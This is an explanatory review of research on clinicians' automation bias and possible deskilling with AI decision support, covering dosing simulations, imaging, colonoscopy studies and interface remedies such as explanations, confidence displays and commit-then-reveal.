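The best evidence that doctors can resist wrong advice comes from a simulated intensive-care unit. Researchers sent 38 intensive-care doctors on a ward round of six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors could examine a mannequin, its charts and a monitor showing its vital signs. For each patient, they prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had written all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were unsafe because the doses were extreme. Finally, each doctor said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

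The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. For one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, and 36 of the 38 doctors kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had wanted to stop the recommendation but changed their minds.

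Several features of the experiment made errors easier to catch than in the studies of mammograms and X-rays. The doses were extreme, the doctors had already written their own prescriptions, and the researchers had told them nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. The researchers also asked the doctors directly whether to stop each recommendation, which nobody does on an ordinary ward.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but did not look significantly more at the charts, the monitor or the patient to find out what was wrong. They changed their vasopressor doses more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, but their fluid doses less. A doctor who stops a dangerous order may therefore still let it influence her own prescription.

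Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not. An automated classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about how often they followed wrong advice, because a small number of accepted errors would barely affect a comparison of all the notes.

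### What experience protects against

In the mammogram study, the very experienced radiologists did better on the cases with wrong suggestions. They might have resisted the advice, or they might have been better at reading those mammograms. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* helps to separate these explanations, because its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there.

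| Readers' experience | Rated these scans normal without AI | Rated them normal with the false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 60% | 47% |
| Great | 63% | 63% |

Without AI, all three groups judged these scans about equally well. They differed only when the AI gave them a false finding, so experience seems to have helped readers resist the wrong advice. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

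In an experiment on autism diagnosis, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even larger gap between trainees and fully trained clinicians. When the software was wrong, trainees got none of their cases right, while the clinicians got two-thirds right. But the 21 participants made only 42 decisions with the software in total, and its advice was wrong in fewer than half of them. The trained clinicians scored higher with wrong advice than with right advice (67% against 56%), which suggests that chance played a large part.

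Experience did not help in the intensive-care simulation, where junior and senior doctors stopped similar shares of unsafe recommendations. Juniors asked for a second opinion more often (in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for seniors), so they stopped or escalated a slightly larger share overall (94%, compared with 91%). A junior doctor who can easily reach a senior colleague may be as safe as a senior doctor working alone.

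The results may be mixed partly because some advice is easier to check. A reader can inspect a marked spot on a brain scan and dismiss it, but checking a diagnosis or an overall category takes much of the work of making it from scratch. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that this helps explain why AI has improved detection on images but has not clearly improved open-ended diagnosis.

### What laboratory error rates cannot show

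A hospital cannot assume that its own doctors miss errors at any of these rates. Researchers plant many errors to have enough to measure. The advice was wrong in a quarter of the X-ray cases, 30% of the 40 scored mammograms and, for one group, half of the language-model cases. Sánchez notes that the error rate in the mammogram study was far above that of systems in clinical use.

Frequent errors in the experiments could make participants suspicious, and doctors would then catch a smaller share of errors on a ward where the software is nearly always right. But participants in a web experiment have no real patient to protect, no colleague to ask and often less information than usual, so they may check less carefully than they would at work. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

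Researchers also choose how hard each error is to spot. An extreme dose is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a diagnosis, and real software may make both kinds of error in unknown proportions. The laboratory results show that experts can miss errors they are capable of catching, but a hospital has to measure for itself how often this happens.

These experiments do not show that AI makes care worse overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its result is compatible with the eye-tracking study, because a system can help readers find more cancers in total while making them more likely to miss the ones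 it fails to detect.

### Human review as a safeguard

Human review is supposed to make it acceptable to use software that sometimes makes mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, describes the hope that the human reader and the AI will catch each other's errors. It adds that recent studies cast doubt on this, and that automation bias can make readers less able to oversee the AI.

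When the software is right, a doctor who checks carefully and one who signs without looking both give the patient the right dose. Review makes patients safer only when the software is wrong, so its value as a safeguard depends on the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that reviewers notice and correct:

errors that reach patients = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a group of hospitals receives 100,000 dose recommendations a year and 2% of them are wrong. The software then makes 2,000 errors.

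| Catch rate | Errors that doctors correct | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 200 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 400 | 1,600 |

If the hospitals assume a catch rate of 90% and the true rate is 50%, five times as many wrong doses reach patients as the hospitals expect. As in Dell'Acqua's model, better software can lead to more wrong decisions. If a new version halves the software's errors from 2,000 to 1,000 a year but the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the number of wrong doses reaching patients rises from 400 to 500 a year.

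An average catch rate also doesn't show which errors get through. Suppose 1,600 of the original 2,000 errors are glaring, such as a tenfold overdose, and doctors catch 95% of them. The other 400 are plausible doses based on an outdated blood result, and doctors catch 20% of those. The overall catch rate is 80%, but 320 of the 400 errors that reach patients are of the plausible kind, which may be no less harmful.

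Doctors' performance alone can overstate how often they will catch the software's mistakes, because seeing its output can change their judgement. In the eye-tracking study, readers working unaided found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. A hospital that relied on this figure would expect its readers to miss 29 of every 100 such cancers, but with the AI switched on they would miss 61. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, but a hospital that reasoned this way would still be counting on an independent check that it no longer has.

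Overall accuracy is also a poor warning sign. In the mammogram study, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong, their overall accuracy would be 78.5%, about one percentage point lower than if every suggestion were right. A hospital watching only that figure could miss that its radiologists were misreading four in five of the cases with wrong suggestions.

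Sánchez observes that a doctor can satisfy a requirement for human oversight, including a legal one, by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The signature may also make an error harder to find later, because a wrong dose enters the record as a doctor's decision and the next doctor may assume that a colleague weighed the evidence.

### One fault in many hospitals

Doctors who work without software make different mistakes, so one often catches another's. If they all use the same software, a single fault can give them the same wrong advice, and a second reviewer adds less protection. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of the errors let 25% through. If both accept the same plausible but wrong recommendations, the second catches nothing that the first missed, and 50% get through.

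A shared fault can also do a lot of harm before anyone sees a pattern. Suppose 200 hospitals use the dosing software, and at each one it uses an outdated creatinine value for one patient a week. That makes 10,400 wrong recommendations a year. If doctors catch half, 5,200 patients get a wrong dose. Each hospital has only 26 of these cases, spread over many doctors and twelve months, so any one of them could look like bad luck.

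Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily judge how the model performed across a whole population, and its weaknesses went unnoticed.

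Experts cannot detect some faults by reviewing individual cases, however carefully. Sánchez also cites an audit of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past health spending as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money is spent on care for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version based on a direct measure of illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor who checked one patient's score against that patient's spending would have found nothing wrong, so the organisation has to look for this kind of error in data on many patients.

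A fault in software that many hospitals use is easier to correct than hundreds of doctors' separate mistakes, because one update can fix it in every hospital. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and doctors who routinely accept the software's advice are less likely to notice it.

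## Do experts lose skill when they use the system routinely?

Two colonoscopy studies from 2025 had conflicting results. At four Polish clinics, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after the clinics introduced it than before. At a Japanese centre, researchers followed doctors for three years and found no such decline. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it remains uncertain whether routine use erodes an expert's skill. There is firmer evidence that people who let AI do an unfamiliar task for them learn less about it.

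### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A doctor who worked out antibiotic doses herself for 20 years and has relied on software for the last five may have lost some of her skill. A younger colleague who has had the software since his first week may never have developed that skill. Deskilling means losing a skill one already had, so the term applies only to her. To detect deskilling, a hospital can compare her unaided accuracy now with her unaided accuracy before the software arrived. Her colleague has no earlier record, so the hospital has to compare him with people who learned without the software.

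*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of how people use AI at work mostly reflect the skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but not at the scale at which people now use AI. A hospital could therefore see good results from its experienced staff for years while its newer staff fail to learn.

The two problems may also need different remedies. Hiding the recommended dose lets the older doctor practise a skill she already has, but her colleague may need someone to teach him that skill.

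### The adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for cancers and for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the live video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to get fewer bowel cancers in later years, so clinics use the rate to judge how well a doctor searches.

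The rate also depends on patients' ages. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so a clinic's rate can fall simply because its patients are younger. The rate counts tiny and large adenomas equally. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) warns that current AI systems mainly help doctors find tiny adenomas, so a higher rate may no longer mean fewer cancers.

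### Poland: a fall within months

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had 8 to 39 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction of AI, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

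The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) that they did without AI afterwards. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, stayed the same, which suggests that the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

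All four clinics introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. Poland also suspended its national bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustment missed, since the reason for the examination was missing from the records in 37% of the unaided cases. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

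The colonoscopies done with AI give a further reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, about three points more than in unaided colonoscopies from the same months, but less than the 28.4% they had achieved before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 points on average. If the patients had been similar and the doctors had searched as well as before, the rate with AI should have risen above 28.4%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have searched less well even with AI, or both. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

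The fall varied widely between clinics:

| Clinic | Rate before AI | Unaided rate after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. This could be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few doctors, a change in the patients or habits of a handful could greatly affect the overall result.

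Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues play down the effect of time, arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that people used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If the doctors have only stopped searching carefully, giving them a reason to pay attention would help more than retraining.

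### Japan: no decline over three years

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports 53 doctors and describes the study as non-randomised.

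The researchers used propensity-score matching to make the two groups of patients comparable. This method uses recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's chance of being examined with AI, then pairs patients who had similar chances but were examined in different kinds of room. Matching left 2,356 patients in each group. The researchers also divided the doctors into high detectors, whose detection rate before AI was at least 25%, and low detectors, whose rate was lower. They tracked both groups of doctors with a cumulative sum, a running total that goes up or down after each colonoscopy depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line.

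With AI, both groups of doctors improved. Without it, high detectors also improved, while low detectors showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls these results the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill doctors. It also points out that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI system on its research team.

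"Robust" is probably too strong. The researchers excluded 70% of the patients who had a colonoscopy in those years, so the results may not apply to everyone the centre examined. Over three years, doctors can also improve because they gain experience or know their results are being tracked. If using AI reduced their skill, these gains could have hidden the loss. The researchers could have checked for this by comparing them with doctors who never used AI, but the doctors in the study worked both with and without it.

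Henry and East also suspect that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7% of those they examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group attributes this gap to unrecorded differences between the patients. But the reply's figures are inconsistent. It gives 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which is 1.3% and 0.7% of 2,356 patients. Recalculating the rates of high-grade adenomas, the most abnormal ones, in the same way also narrows the gap, from 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it to 3.4% and 3.1%.

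If patients with more disease tended to go to the rooms without AI, the doctors' unaided detection rate would overstate their skill. But an imbalance that stayed the same for three years would not hide a decline. To hide one, the patients in those rooms would have had to become steadily more likely to have adenomas.

### Why the results may differ

| | Poland | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, at four clinics | 53, at one centre |
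| Length of study | About three months before AI and three after | Three years |
| What determined whether AI was on | The date | The room |
| Comparison | Unaided rate before and after AI arrived | Trend in detection with and without AI |
| Where unaided rates started high | Largest falls | Improvement |

The length of the studies may explain part of the difference. If doctors search less carefully in their first months with AI and then adapt, a short study would find a fall that a three-year trend might not show. The screening suspension could also explain most of the Polish result, or the Japanese centre may have trained or supervised its doctors in ways that protected their skills.

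Doctors' level of experience probably does not explain the fall in detection in the Polish study. All the doctors in the study were experienced, and years of experience did not significantly predict detection. The editorial nevertheless states that the fall was especially large among less experienced doctors.

A difference in how doctors used the same kind of tool is harder to rule out. A doctor who searches the bowel carefully and then compares her findings with the AI's marks gets immediate feedback on what she missed, while one who waits for the marks gets little practice at searching. The Japanese high detectors may have used AI in the first way and the Polish doctors in the second, but neither study measured this.

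### Part-time use and deliberate withholding

Doctors in both countries continued to do many colonoscopies without AI, although nobody had arranged this to preserve their skills. The Polish clinics were in a randomised trial of AI, so their equipment automatically switched AI on or off for whole days. After AI was introduced, doctors there did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. In Japan, half of the rooms had AI.

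If AI did cause the Polish fall, working unaided in nearly half of all cases did not prevent it. This weakens the argument for withholding AI output, because a hospital that hid it in one case in ten would give its doctors much less unaided practice. But the fall might have been larger if AI had been on every day. The Japanese result fits equally well with regular unaided work preserving skill and with AI being harmless however often doctors use it.

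Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing doctors who have AI in every case with doctors who have it in only some. Neither study did this, so neither shows whether deliberately withholding AI works. In Poland, AI stayed on or off for a whole day, and in Japan it depended on the room. Hiding the output unpredictably in individual cases might affect doctors' attention differently.

### Learning with AI help

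*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what programmers learn when AI helps them with something new. More than half of the 52 participants had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a Python code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

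The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. It averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also reports a gap of 17%, although its 4.15-point difference is only 15% of the quiz's 27 points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned more as a result.

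Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and another four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and solved their own errors averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

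Most of these participants were experienced programmers but beginners with Trio, so the experiment shows a failure to acquire a skill, not the loss of one. A comparable hospital case would be an experienced doctor who starts prescribing a new drug and sees the software's recommended dose from the first day.

AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors, some of whom had learned colonoscopy with AI and some without. Those trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when working independently, although with so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result. But a tool that points to a missed growth still leaves the trainee to handle the camera and examine the bowel, whereas an assistant that writes all the code leaves the programmer little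 to practise.

### Giving up sooner

Working with AI may also make people less willing to persist without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, who were members of the public, not experts. They solved fraction problems or answered questions about short texts. About half had an AI assistant for most of the session, which lasted about 15 minutes. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

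| Experiment | People analysed | Final problems solved: AI group / no-AI group | Final problems skipped: AI group / no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could qualify by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took beforehand without AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

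In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% for the group without AI. The groups had scored about equally on the first test, but again the participants chose how to use the AI.

These experiments do not clearly show a loss of skill either. The group without AI had just spent the session practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake, so at least part of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that getting fast answers changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before. A similar effect could make experienced doctors search less patiently on days without AI. But these participants, unlike doctors with a patient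 to protect, lost nothing by skipping a problem.

### When a lost skill matters

Outages may not be the most important reason to preserve doctors' unaided skill, though they are the most obvious. Suppose a clinic does 10,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is unavailable for 100 of them. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen by six points, they find adenomas in about six fewer patients during the outages. If AI raises the rate by eight points in the other 9,900 colonoscopies, they find adenomas in about 790 more patients. On these figures, a clinic that worried only about outages would have little reason to preserve the skill. AI's net benefit is smaller if doctors also search less carefully when it is on, as the Polish figures may indicate. Outages are more serious for dosing, because every doctor in the hospital loses the software at once and they may all be out of practice.

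Doctors still need their own skill to treat unusual patients, even when the software is running. Muscle produces creatinine, so a man who has lost a leg may have a low level even though his kidneys work poorly. Software that does not account for this will overestimate how fast he clears the antibiotic. His doctor has to recognise that the usual calculation does not apply and work out a dose without it.

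Doctors also need the skill every day to judge the software's ordinary recommendations. The programmers who learned with AI were weakest at finding errors, the ability they would most need to supervise AI-written code. If skill declines in this way, experts accept errors while the system appears to be working normally.

### Does the skill come back?

Very little evidence shows whether experts regain lost skill after they stop using AI. The Polish data end in March 2022, when the clinics were still using AI on alternate sets of days, so they cannot show what would have happened if AI had been removed. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks, and Liu and colleagues tested people as soon as they took the AI away, so it is unknown whether either gap would have lasted until the next day.

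Recovery probably depends on what the expert has lost. Attention might return quickly once people know they are working without the software, as it partly did in the flight simulation after the researchers switched it off. But if inattention caused the fall in the Polish study, whole days without AI were not enough to reverse it. Knowledge and manual skill may take longer to rebuild, and a doctor who never acquired them will have to learn them from someone who still has them.

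Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which some clinics would start with AI and others without, then swap. The first half would show whether unaided detection falls compared with clinics that have not used AI, and the second half would show whether it recovers after AI is removed. Researchers would need at least 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point fall.

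## Which remedies keep the system's output on screen?

Some remedies show experts the system's output in every case but try to stop them relying on it too much. The software can explain its recommendation or display its estimated confidence, the interface can make experts think or answer before seeing the recommendation, and training can prepare them for the system's mistakes. In experiments, the more effective of these remedies cut acceptance of wrong advice by about 15 to 20 percentage points. But people often rejected more correct advice too, so overall accuracy improved little or not at all.

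### Explanations

When dosing software displays "Creatinine normal; weight 70 kg" beside its recommendation, the doctor can compare this explanation with the record and see that this morning's creatinine is twice as high. The explanation protects the patient only if the doctor makes that comparison.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely judge each explanation on its merits because doing so takes effort. People instead form a general view of how competent the software is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, summarise earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In other experiments, explanations made no visible difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. In one, people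 ended up agreeing with wrong advice about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the recommendation or also saw how much each factor had contributed to it.

A poor explanation can also make correct advice less useful. In another experiment, 22 master's students in AI solved 19 logic puzzles with a simulated chatbot. They did worse when a correct answer came with an irrelevant explanation than when it came with a sound one, but were about as confident. The chatbot always gave the same answer and explanation for a given puzzle, so the puzzles with irrelevant explanations may have been harder.

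Explanations seem to help most when they make checking easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research suggesting that people would make fewer errors if engaging with an explanation took less effort or brought more benefit. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed less reliance on a language model's wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Sources and inconsistencies both help the reader find a fault quickly. In the dosing software, "Creatinine from two days ago; newer result available" would be more useful than "Creatinine normal" because it identifies the problem.

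### Confidence values

A confidence value is quicker to read than an explanation, and it can direct the expert's attention to doubtful cases. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested it on 108 people who answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with a bare recommendation, and finally with one of six aids. Of the 203 answers that were right before people saw a wrong bare recommendation, 94 became wrong afterwards.

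People who saw the software's confidence beside their own became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), but those who had to answer AI-generated questions about the recommendation did not (p = 0.30). Each aid had only 18 participants, and everyone saw their aid on a third look at the same question, so part of the gain may come from the extra thought. The paper's findings on written and visual explanations contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence value to an explanation, although their software displayed the value only when its confidence was low.

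Confidence values cannot reveal errors that the software cannot detect. In the dosing example, the software displays 92% confidence because it treats the two-day-old creatinine value as current. A high value may discourage the check that would expose the mistake.

Suppose a doctor receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and catches half of the errors. The hospital then shows a confidence value with each recommendation. The value is low for 150 of them, including 30 of the wrong ones. If she now catches 90% of those 30 errors but only 10% of the other 20, she catches 29 in all, up from 25. Of the 21 errors she still misses, 18 have a high confidence value.

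### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 members of the US public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI and made it pick the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

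Some participants had no AI. Others used one of two explanation designs, which displayed the recommendation and its explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence value when the software was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

- **On demand:** participants had to click a button to see the recommendation.
- **Wait:** the recommendation appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

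Most participants tried two of the designs, with 12 scored meals for each. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The figure of 49% comes from people who judged the same meals without seeing the advice. Forcing therefore undid less than half the damage from wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. When the researchers counted both choices, the ingredient and its replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

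Forcing did not significantly improve accuracy across all the meals, and a rough calculation from the averages suggests why. When the advice was right, people must have chosen the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the explanation designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the software was wrong and lowered it by about five where it was right. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the software erred in more than about one case in five. With dosing software that errs in one case in 20, accuracy would fall by about four points. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the five-point loss, which may be partly due to chance. A hospital might still accept such a loss if following a wrong dose does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

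Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less on average, though these differences could be due to chance. The more people liked or trusted a design, the less often they were right when its advice was wrong. A hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction could therefore pick the design whose users make the most mistakes when the advice is wrong.

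The researchers also used four questions to measure how much each person enjoys effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, and split the participants at the median. Among those who enjoy it more, forcing cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence for that is weaker than it seems, because the share of right ingredients on meals with wrong advice rose by similar amounts in both groups, 21 and 17 points. Only the group with the higher scores trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less.

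On a ward, a doctor who signs 60 orders a day would spend half an hour waiting if each recommendation took 30 seconds to appear. The effect might also fade. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* notes that most experiments with such steps last a single session, and that people may learn to click through a familiar prompt as they do with frequent warnings. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which software could learn to identify.

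### Commit-then-reveal

In the "update" design, a form of commit-then-reveal, the expert records a decision before seeing the system's output and may then revise it. The output cannot anchor her first judgement, and she practises deciding for herself in every case. The first decision also shows what she would have done alone, which a hospital needs to know to calculate her reliance level.

However, people who answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend their first answer. Le and colleagues cite research in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but radiologists also used the AI less when it was more accurate than they were. In another experiment, people were less likely to follow advice that contradicted a decision they had already made. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they accepted correct advice.

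Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary reference tools, then entered their answers, saw the AI's analysis, and kept or revised them. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

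| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference tools | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect the patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (p = 0.026). They also took slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688. That difference could be chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure, all of them in the group that answered first.

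These results do not show that commit-then-reveal fails to protect against wrong advice. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors, so anything that made doctors keep their own answers was likely to lower their scores. Everett and colleagues did not report separately how often doctors accepted wrong advice. In the answer-first group, doctors' scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. The intensive-care doctors who stopped 83% of unsafe doses had also prescribed before seeing the AI's dose, but that experiment had no comparison group that saw the AI's dose first.

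In the trial, the doctor's answers also appeared to influence the AI's, even though the AI had instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. This influence makes the AI a poor check on the doctor's judgment. Designers can avoid it by having the system produce its output before it receives the expert's answer. Dosing software that calculates from laboratory values alone would not have this problem.

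Commit-then-reveal may also protect less in daily use than in an experiment. A doctor who knows that the system's answer will appear next can enter any plausible dose to see it. Her first answer is then neither useful practice nor a fair measure of her unaided accuracy.

### Partial explanations and evidence without a recommendation

Software can also give people only part of the reasoning and leave them to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested such partial explanations in two online experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. In tasks like these, full explanations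 may work better because they let people check each step of the solution.

Le and colleagues went further and hid the recommendation while still displaying evidence. They asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their software calculated how strongly each feature of a house, such as its age, counted for or against each price:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the price is right) / P(feature, if another price is right) ]

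Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are less than ten years old, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3, so a low age has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A feature that is more common among the other houses has a negative weight. If all three prices are equally likely initially and the features are independent, the software can add up the weights for each price and predict the one with the highest total.

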